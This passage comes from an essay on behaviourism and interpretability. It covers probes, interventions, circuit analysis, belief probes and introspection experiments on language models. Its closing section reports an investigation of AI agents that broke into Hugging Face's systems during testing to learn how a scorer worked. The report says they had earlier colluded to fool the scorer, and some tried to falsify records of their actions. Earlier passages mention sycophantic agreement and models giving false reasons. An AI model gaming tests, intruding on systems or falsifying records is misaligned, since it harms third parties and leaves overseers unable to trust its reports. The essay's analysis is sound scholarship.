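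Futrell and Mahowald think linguists should look for more biases like this one. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their reply to commentaries, they say that language models do not replace linguistic theories but do show that what a learner brings to language can be soft preferences, some of which are also useful for other tasks. They argue that linguists can learn from a model even if it can also learn impossible languages. Humans might be able to learn such languages too. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Others cite the same experiment as evidence that the brain handles possible and impossible rules differently, so learning speed may be the wrong thing to compare.

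### What success at learning leaves open

People who say that language models vindicate behaviourism often run together three claims:

- Prediction and reward are enough for a system to learn a language.
- A system that learns in this way has no inner structure that matters.
- An explanation of what the system does can stop at its inputs and outputs, including those of its training.

Language models are strong evidence that a suitable network, given enough text, can learn language from prediction and reward alone. It is still an open question whether a child could learn it this way. Even if so, it would not follow that the child or the network lacks inner structure.

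English speakers turn the statement "The dog will sleep" into the question "Will the dog sleep?" This fits two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will sleep", where moving the first auxiliary produces the nonsensical "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, in which networks trained on examples that fit both rules tended to learn a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same examples with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the main-clause rule.

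Learners can therefore acquire different rules from the same examples. A behaviourist can count the training objective as part of a network's history, and can find out which rule the network follows by giving it new sentences. But to explain why it responds to those sentences as it does, one has to say what it learned from the training sentences. Experimenters have also found internal states in language models that carry grammatical information, and have changed the models' output by altering those states.

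The claim that explanation can stop at inputs and outputs has a further problem. After training, the network's response depends on its parameters and the prompt (and on chance, if the program picks tokens at random). Two copies with the same parameters would respond alike even if one had been trained for years and an engineer had typed in the other's parameters. As with the drinks machine, the history matters only because of the state it left behind. Skinner doubted that psychologists could often get independent information about such a state, but for a network that information is available in full.

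A behaviour analyst can fairly answer that a list of billions of numbers explains nothing to anyone, and that "the raters rewarded agreement" is more useful. It often is more useful for deciding how to train the next model. But rewarding agreement might produce a model that gives in to any user who objects, or one that gives in only on matters of opinion. The developers would have to know which model they had before they could predict how it would respond when a user insists that seven times five is thirty-six.

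## Finding representations inside neural networks

To find out which kind the model is, the developers could question it at length or look inside it. Mechanistic interpretability takes the second approach. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare this work to the change in psychology in the 1960s, when many psychologists gave up behaviourism and began to study mental representations. They think most research on deep learning still rests on the behaviourist assumption that studying a system's behaviour is enough to explain it. They count saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output, as behaviourist in this sense. They want researchers to also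 study what a model represents and what operations it performs on those representations.

Tolman and Chomsky had to infer inner states from behaviour, whereas researchers who study a neural network can directly read the numbers that make up its inner states but don't know what those numbers do.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to treating the studies of behaviour and mechanism as rivals, a contrast they call "at best, misleading". Researchers learn from behaviour what needs explaining, and they can use unusual mistakes to rule out some mechanisms, as Lashley did with slips of the tongue. They also judge most changes to a network's insides by their effect on its output. Davies and Khakzar call the two approaches complementary, so the objection applies better to people who expect the study of mechanisms to replace the study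 of behaviour.

### Probes and interventions

An activation is a number that a network computes while turning an input into an output. Activations depend on the input, unlike the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. When a language model processes "The keys to the cabinet", each of its layers, or stages of computation, produces a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for each token.

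A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To look for grammatical number, a researcher collects many sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, and records the activations at some layer. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 3, and the learned weights are 0.5, 1 and 0.2. The total is 0.6, and the probe labels the subject plural whenever the total is above zero. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences.

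As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network. A powerful probe can compute much of the answer itself. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme example, in which engineers train a language model to write captions from the activations of a fixed image network. The language model is a probe by the definition above, but its success would not show that the image network contained captions. A linear probe can compute less by itself, but it misses information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

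An intervention is a change made to a network's activations to see how the output changes. In ablation, the experimenter removes something, for example by setting some activations to zero. In patching, the experimenter replaces some activations with the values they had for a different input.

### Harding's three conditions

A successful probe shows that a network's activations carry information about something, as smoke does about fire, to use an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). This isn't enough to show that the network represents that thing, because the information may have no effect on the network's output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a general problem for probing and adds that interventions can help with it.

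Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates them and gives a test for each. The last column of the table applies the tests to whether a model represents the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" as plural.

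| Condition | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Information: the activations carry information about the property | Train a probe | The probe answers "plural" |
| Use: the network uses this information in its task | Remove the information | The model gets worse at choosing "are" over "is" |
| Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property | Patch in activations from a sentence with a singular subject | The model continues with "is", as if there were one key |

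The test for use is easy to get wrong, because removing activations can damage a network in ways unrelated to the information being tested. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions hardly changed the preference. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so although the model depended on these neurons, they cannot have carried much information about any particular capital.

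Harding included misrepresentation because a theory of representation should help explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher could change the activations until a probe classifies "waltzes" as a noun, and see whether the model then accepts the sentence.

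This condition is also the most disputed of the three. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. Chomsky made the deeper objection that we apply a standard of our own when we say a visual system has made a mistake. Harding can reply that engineers specified the network's task and its measure of success before training. This reply works better for a network than for a frog, but as Harding acknowledges, a language model goes through several kinds of training with different objectives. If raters reward agreement, a state that makes the model agree with a mistaken user has done what that stage of training favoured, even though the answer is false.

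As with place cells, Chomsky could describe all three results without mentioning content. Harding does not claim to refute this, and offers the conditions as parts of a theory of representation, not as a complete one. The conditions do rule out Chomsky's less demanding use of the word "representation".

### A board game inside a network

The best-known early experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to their own colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show what the board looks like.

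In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated legal games of Othello. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the next move it rated most likely was illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

To test whether the model had learned only which moves tend to follow which, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Slightly more powerful probes got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. So the more powerful probes' accuracy came mostly from what the network had learned in training, not from the probes themselves.

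They then edited the network's activations partway through its computation until the probe's output changed for one square, and let the remaining layers finish. They compared the moves the model now predicted with the legal moves on the board with that square changed. The predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model cannot have learned from its training games.

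This meets all three of Harding's conditions fairly well. The activations carried information about the board, the network used that information, and after an edit the network predicted moves that fit a different board from the one in the game.

In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found out why the linear probes had failed. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activations track whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Li and colleagues had labelled the discs black or white, as a human spectator would. To get from ownership to colour, a probe also has to take account of whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two in the right way. When the researchers trained linear probes on "mine" and "theirs" instead, the probes were right about 99% of the time.

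*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that the model works out the board with many separate rules for particular patterns of moves. If so, a network can represent a board accurately without using anything like the general rule a person would use to update it.

### From Dallas to Austin

The Othello experimenters knew what to look for, which is harder to know with ordinary text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a method that doesn't require choosing a property in advance. They examined, for example, how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

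The model might have stored a direct link from Dallas and "capital" to Austin. Or it might have got from Dallas to Texas first, and from Texas to Austin. Its answer is the same either way, as with the calculator that carries digits and the one that uses a table. Lindsey and colleagues investigated in four steps:

1. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. It consisted of about 30 million features, which here means units that are each active for only a few kinds of input.
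2. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them most. Some were active for texts about Texas, for example.
3. They traced which features contributed to which for this prompt, discarded the weakest links, and grouped similar features by hand. In the resulting diagram, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". A weaker link also ran directly from Dallas to Austin.
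4. They tested the diagram on the original model. Suppressing the Texas features made "Austin" less likely. Replacing them with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The last result is hard to explain if the model had only a direct link, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. It also looks like misrepresentation in Harding's sense, since the model answered as it would if Dallas were in California.

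Lindsey and colleagues described the method's limits. It gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the diagrams captured a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute does not reproduce the original exactly. The method also cannot explain why the network's attention mechanism draws on particular earlier words, because it takes those as given. The labels and groups depend on the researchers' judgement.

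Later work makes it less likely that the substitute produced the intermediate step. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated the task with 50 questions about state capitals on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the network's ordinary neurons. According to Yavuz's summary, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer.

### Many explanations of one network

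An intervention can show that a group of neurons matters without showing that it is the only group that could perform the same function. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests would identify a single explanation in a network small enough for them to try a huge number of candidates.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A circuit is a set of units in a network, together with the connections between them, that is supposed to perform a task. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings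 per circuit, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network.

One neuron can be read as two different logic gates, depending on the threshold we choose for counting it as "on". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only activations above 1.5.

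Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Like Quine's equivalent grammars, these procedures give the same output for every input but go through different steps. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the neurons, and found 159 ways of matching them to the network, including perfect matches for both.

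Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Large models have many tasks to perform, so the same effect may reduce the number in them. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

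Some of these explanations are compatible. Méloux and colleagues' test establishes only that each of 85 circuits can compute XOR alone, and all 85 can have that ability at once, just as two staircases can both lead upstairs. The explanations conflict only if each is meant to describe how the whole network computes XOR.

Similar results have appeared for language models. A common test sentence is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits that both do this task perfectly but share only 4.1% of their combined parts.

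Yavuz looked for such alternatives in three small models, using two-step questions like the one about Dallas. The models answer "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. When Yavuz selected twelve neurons and patched in their values from the simpler question of who the main character is, the answer changed to "Simba". Across all the questions, this worked in 26 of 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did.

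Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. For *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two models needed seven and eight. Of the 28 cases in which patching the whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, 17 had two non-overlapping subsets that could each do the same. This happened mostly when the model had been less confident in its answer. Patching in values from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was just disruption. These are pilot results from models far smaller than the leading ones. But they do show that it is a much weaker claim to say that patching twelve neurons changed the answer than to say that those neurons are how the model answers.

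### Matching any algorithm to any network

The problem gets worse when researchers look for an algorithm in patterns spread over many neurons. They need an alignment map, a function that turns activations into values of the algorithm's variables and back.

One algorithm for the sentence about the mango uses a variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then answers with the other person's name. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, an experimenter takes the variable's value from a sentence where the giver is named first and uses the map to put it into the network's activations for the original sentence. If it does, the network's answer should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". The share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how well the algorithm matches the network.

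Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output. If the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and then choose activations that make the network give that answer. The map computes the answer itself, much as the programmers worked out the replies for Block's conversation machine.

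In practice, experimenters can find such maps even for networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues got a perfect match with language models whose parameters were still random. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that had failed to learn the task. So a successful intervention is not enough to show that a network follows an algorithm, unless there is some limit on how the experimenter maps one onto the other.

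### Choosing between explanations

The obvious limit is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, linear maps matched the algorithm well only as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But allowing only linear maps relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify their preference for linear maps.

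One could also prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this will settle much, asking why we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three measures of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently: the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

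A better test is whether an explanation correctly predicts the effects of interventions that nobody used in finding it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tried it on sentences with other names, it mostly failed. A map that had found how the network represents people should have worked for the new names too. The same test applies to the neuron with activations 0, 1 and 2. If it is an OR gate, changing its activation from 1 to 2 should make no difference to the rest of the network, and if it is an AND gate, changing it from 0 to 1 should make none. If both changes make a difference, the neuron is neither, and it is better described as counting the inputs.

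Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of success fruitfulness, and it is one of a list of explanatory virtues that they draw from the philosophy of science. Another is co-explanation, which measures how much better an explanation E accounts for several results together than one at a time:

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

If E gives each of two results a probability of ½ but implies that they always occur together, the ratio is ½ divided by ¼, or 2, which is one bit. Miller's argument for including thirst was of this kind, since it linked three different measures.

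They also want explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between fit and complexity:

log P(data | E) − k(E)

Here k measures complexity. Unrestricted alignment maps do badly by this standard because they fit the data only by becoming very complicated, and slightly different maps would also fit other algorithms.

These virtues are more useful as a checklist than as a formula for choosing the best explanation, because nobody knows how to weigh one against another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's motivating example suggests that researchers can still make progress. Two teams had published conflicting accounts of how networks learn to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. They turned their account into a proof that a network would get at least 95% of its answers right, and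 the proof worked for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier accounts.

Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be one right way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. That is a good reason to accept descriptions at different levels, but it does not help with rival accounts at the same level, such as two algorithms that go through different steps.

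### Underdetermination in a network

This situation resembles those Quine described, but the results so far are better evidence of underdetermination than of indeterminacy. They show that many explanations can pass particular tests, but other facts about the same network, such as how it responds to new names or interventions, can still rule some of them out. Méloux and colleagues compare the problem to underdetermination in physics.

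This answer has a limit, though. When two theories of the brain fit the evidence, we can usually suppose that some unobserved fact about the neurons makes one of them true. In a neural network, we can observe every parameter and activation. If two accounts matched on all of these and on the result of every possible intervention, there would be no hidden fact to make only one of them true. By the test that Moore draws from Quine, they would be physically equivalent. They might then be two notations for one account, as when we swap the labels 0 and 1. If they still differed on which algorithm the network used, that question would be indeterminate.

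Nobody has shown that this happens in a trained language model, and the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted had to pass only a few kinds of test. Even if it did happen, the indeterminacy would be much narrower than the one Quine claimed for translation. Researchers might have no way to say which of two algorithms the model used to get from Dallas to Austin, but it would still be a fact that changing certain activations makes the model answer "Sacramento".

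## Whether networks have beliefs and goals

Even if a language model answers "Austin" because its activations represent Texas, the model may not believe that Dallas is in Texas. An activation pattern that represents Texas is like a word, whereas a belief is more like a sentence that someone accepts. Similarly, the woman at the door might have rain in mind only because she hopes for it, without believing that it will rain.

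The philosopher David Chalmers builds a research programme on this distinction in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Much interpretability research looks for the concepts a network uses. Chalmers also wants to find its propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, towards propositions, which can be true or false. If a model's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents that a war has broken out, it might be treating this as a fact or as a goal.

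Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move.

To find propositions, researchers have to show how a network combines concepts. If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France, a probe that detects all four names does not reveal who lives where. Chalmers describes work from 2024 in which Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find people, another to find countries, and a third to find which person the network had paired with which country. Fodor expected this kind of reusable structure, although Chalmers denies that a system needs a language of thought to have propositional attitudes.

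Attitudes such as beliefs and goals are harder to find in a network than concepts. Researchers at Anthropic identified a feature in a Claude model that is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that people can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the feature might correspond to a goal of flattering, the concept of flattery, or just a tendency to flatter. Researchers can train a probe for belief on statements they already know to be true or false, but to train one for goals, they would need some independent way of knowing what the model's goals were.

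### What a belief has to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria for treating an inner state as a belief. With people, one can offer a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, and infer from the choice which they think more likely. A language model cannot collect the dollar, but researchers can examine and change everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an inner state that marks sentences as true or false, and they want it to satisfy four conditions:

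- Accuracy: the state is usually right about questions the model should be able to answer. Otherwise it could not help to explain the model's success.
- Coherence: the state fits together across related sentences. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
- Uniformity: researchers can read the state in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
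- Use: as in Harding's condition of the same name, the model relies on the state to work out what to write.

In their example of use, a model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an experimenter shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

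All four conditions are matters of degree. Uniformity is the least convincing as a condition on belief itself, because a person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and numbers in different ways would still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a less uniform system could have beliefs in some sense. They include the condition mainly because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where the researchers themselves don't know the answers.

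### A truth probe and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. It was highly accurate on their data, which included statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none containing "not". Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, and on a set of common facts accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, even when the probe had also been trained on other negated statements. So the probe met the accuracy requirement on the original data but not the coherence requirement. It was apparently detecting something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not".

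*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) suggests what that might be. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly. But from the fourth to the tenth layer, they rated false negated statements as true and true ones as false. A probe that had picked up nothing relevant would have done about as well as guessing. Perhaps the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "capital of France", and the network processes "not" only later. In the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements worked well on negated ones too.

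The failure may therefore reflect where a probe looks, or which model it examines, more than whether models represent truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise suggests that success with negation depends more on the model than on the probe. In Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), probes generalised better in larger models. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two kinds of statement seem to have little in common apart from being true or false.

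A model trained to predict text might also track how likely a statement is to appear rather than whether it is true. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likelihood. The probes did well on the Spanish words, where likely statements are mostly true, but worse than chance on sets where likely statements are often false. A probe that succeeds on those sets as well must track something other than likelihood.

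This is fairly good evidence that larger models have a state that distinguishes true statements from false ones about simple facts. The evidence that models use this state is weaker. An experimenter can ask a model whether a statement is true, alter the state the probe reads, and see whether the answer gets worse. But this tests the state only in a task about truth. As Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, researchers do not understand a model's whole computation well enough to say what the model should do with a belief in other tasks.

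### When behaviour and measurements disagree

Suppose a user insists that seven times five is thirty-six and the model agrees, but a truth probe that has passed every test classifies the statement as false. Philosophers who disagree about belief will describe this model differently and expect different things of it.

A realist in Fodor's tradition looks for the inner state that functions as a belief. If the probe reads that state, the model believes the answer is thirty-five even though it gave a different answer. The realist then expects the same state to affect other tasks. For example, when asked for the price of seven tickets at £5 each, the model should answer £35, and altering the state should change that answer too.

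If the model charges £35 for the tickets and gives in only when users insist, a follower of Dennett would say we can predict it best by ascribing to it the belief that the answer is thirty-five and a desire to agree with people. On this view, the probe might help us find this pattern, but it could not give us reason to reject a pattern that fitted everything the model did. If the model's answers changed with every rewording of the question, there might be no fact about what it believed. Chalmers puts Dennett in a broadly behaviourist tradition with Quine and Donald Davidson, because all three interpret people from their behaviour. Chalmers prefers the approach of the philosopher David Lewis, who allowed the interpreter to use every physical fact about a person, including facts about the brain.

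The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured traits that led people to leave more offspring, and people track the truth about many things because that helped them do so. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't address the view Shanahan developed in 2023 with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role.

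They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly chooses an object at the start and keeps it. A chatbot that says it has thought of an object may not have chosen one. If we generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. On this view, the chatbot's beliefs and goals belong to a character, and the network can produce many characters. An agreeable character would say "thirty-six". Shanahan would expect the model's apparent beliefs to change with the part it is playing.

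But actors have beliefs of their own, and one who plays a man lost in a forest still knows where the edge of the stage is. The disagreement between Shanahan and the realist is therefore partly empirical. Researchers could have a model play a geographer and then someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and apply the same probe to both performances. If the internal state it measured stayed the same and both performances depended on that state, it would be reasonable to say the network had a belief about the Earth's shape. If the state changed with the character, Shanahan's description would be more accurate.

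Measurements and behaviour can also conflict after researchers edit a model. Chalmers discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit changed its belief and not just its wording. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A realist who thinks the edit replaced one belief with another has to explain why the model could get from the tower to Rome but not from Rome to the tower. As with Stich's forgetful Mrs T, neither "believes" nor "does not believe" seems quite right.

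### Asking the model

One could simply ask a model about its inner states. But models learn from text full of people describing their own minds, so they can produce plausible descriptions whatever is happening inside them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models by changing their activations and seeing whether their reports changed too. The main experiment went as follows:

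1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference served as a pattern for the concept of dust.
2. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what the thought was about.
3. In some trials he added the pattern while the model was answering, and in others he added nothing.
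4. A second model judged the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought before naming it, and name the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, the publicly released versions of Claude gave no false alarms. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusing requests, gave many. Models trained only to predict text also gave false alarms fairly often and did no better overall than chance.

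These rates make a "yes" from Opus 4.1 much more informative than a "no". Suppose an experimenter injects a thought in half the trials, and the model says "yes" in 20% of those trials and in none of the others. Every "yes" is correct. But after a "no", the probability that there was an injection is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%, only slightly less than the 50% before the model answered.

Models sometimes read their own words and inferred what must have caused them. One model, for example, denied noticing anything, mentioned amphitheatres, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. Lindsey did not count such cases as successes. The injections also did not just make the model say "yes" more often, because they had no such effect on unrelated questions that it normally answered "no".

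The injected pattern might also just make the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to have noticed a thought might be a way to bring it up. So Lindsey also told the model that it could discuss any concept if it noticed nothing. The model still reported the injected thought in 18% of 50 trials.

A trained response could also be accurate without depending on what it describes. For instance, a model may correctly call itself a language model only because its developers trained it to. Lindsey's injections rule this out for the successful trials, since the report changed when the inner state did. Training matters, because the models that had learned only to predict text failed. But reports learned by training can still depend on inner states, as in Sellars's story of Jones.

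The successful reports therefore seem to be readings of inner states, though possibly very crude ones. For example, one mechanism might detect that something is unusual while another makes the injected word more likely. Lindsey grants that the mechanisms may be shallow, and says he has not directly shown that the models represent their own thoughts as thoughts. When he injected strong random patterns, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials and said it was about things such as water or home. He suspects the model made up these descriptions. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers seemed to reflect the injected concept.

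Most of these experiments test whether a model can detect a concept such as bread, which is different from detecting a belief or goal about bread. Lindsey came closer in another experiment, where he put the irrelevant word "bread" into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before that word, the model tended to reply that the word was intended. Its replies evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The result also shows that an experimenter can make a model report an intention it never had.

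### What a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated which inner states a model can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they looked for a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to find patterns that make the model ready to mention something when it becomes relevant.

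When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model said "Soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model said "Rugby". This partly answers Shanahan's point about twenty questions, since the model had a particular sport ready before it spoke. But the researchers looked only at the moment before the answer, so the experiment does not show that the model would have kept to one sport through a long game.

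Gurnee and colleagues then split the pattern for a concept into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 6 or 7% of the variation in the whole pattern. Swapping it still put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from reactivating the word patterns in later layers, its effect fell to zero. A model's reports about a concept therefore seem to depend on a small part of how it represents that concept.

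In another test, the model had to predict the next word of a passage, where an adjective was needed. It produced one, but the pattern for "adjective" was not active. When the experimenters first asked what part of speech would come next, the pattern became active as the model read the same passage. So the model can use grammatical information without being ready to report it, as Chomsky said speakers do. Someone who accepted only what a model can say about itself would miss most of what explains its behaviour.

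### The motive for an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how their test's automatic scorer worked, not by stealing the answers.

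METR had three kinds of evidence for this. The agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, which showed that the attack grew out of earlier joint projects to fool the scorer. About 1,300 transcripts recorded what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. Finally, many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for genuine solutions, which made the other motive less plausible.

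A purely behavioural account would begin with the agents' training. Developers reward agents for passing automatic tests, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass. When an agent has an impossible task, the usual methods fail and it tries others. Messages from other agents then prompt it to join in, much as the light prompts the rat to press the bar. This account may well be true, and it suggests useful precautions, such as removing impossible tasks and keeping agents from communicating.

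Behaviourism has more trouble explaining what the agents did. According to METR, they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and worked hard to get round the check. But OpenAI had never set up such a check, so it could not have prompted or rewarded anything they did. The behaviourist can correctly reply that the agents had read a paper about the test, and that the paper was a real stimulus. But the many things they did after reading it have little in common except that they would have helped if there had been a check. As in Dennett's example of the robbery, the simplest way to describe this is to say what the agents believed, even though the belief was false.

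This is enough to justify attributing the motive to the agents in Dennett's sense, provided METR described the pattern correctly. The investigators had only six days, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, though they said these systems were often unreliable. The agents' written reasoning is also uncertain evidence, because models gave false reasons for their answers in experiments that Chalmers cites. But the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, though many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. A realist would also want to know whether a goal inside the network caused the attack, and the messages and transcripts alone cannot establish that. Shanahan could say the agents were playing the part of hackers, but a part that an agent plays for several days on real computers predicts its actions as well as a goal would.

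The explanation by belief also predicts that if agents in the same situation learned from a source they trusted that the scorer made no such check, they would stop trying to get round it, whatever they had been doing until then. A behaviourist could predict this too, but only by treating all the sentences that might convey the news as the same stimulus, and those sentences are alike in their content. METR could not test this prediction on the main model involved, because OpenAI had not made that model available for questioning.
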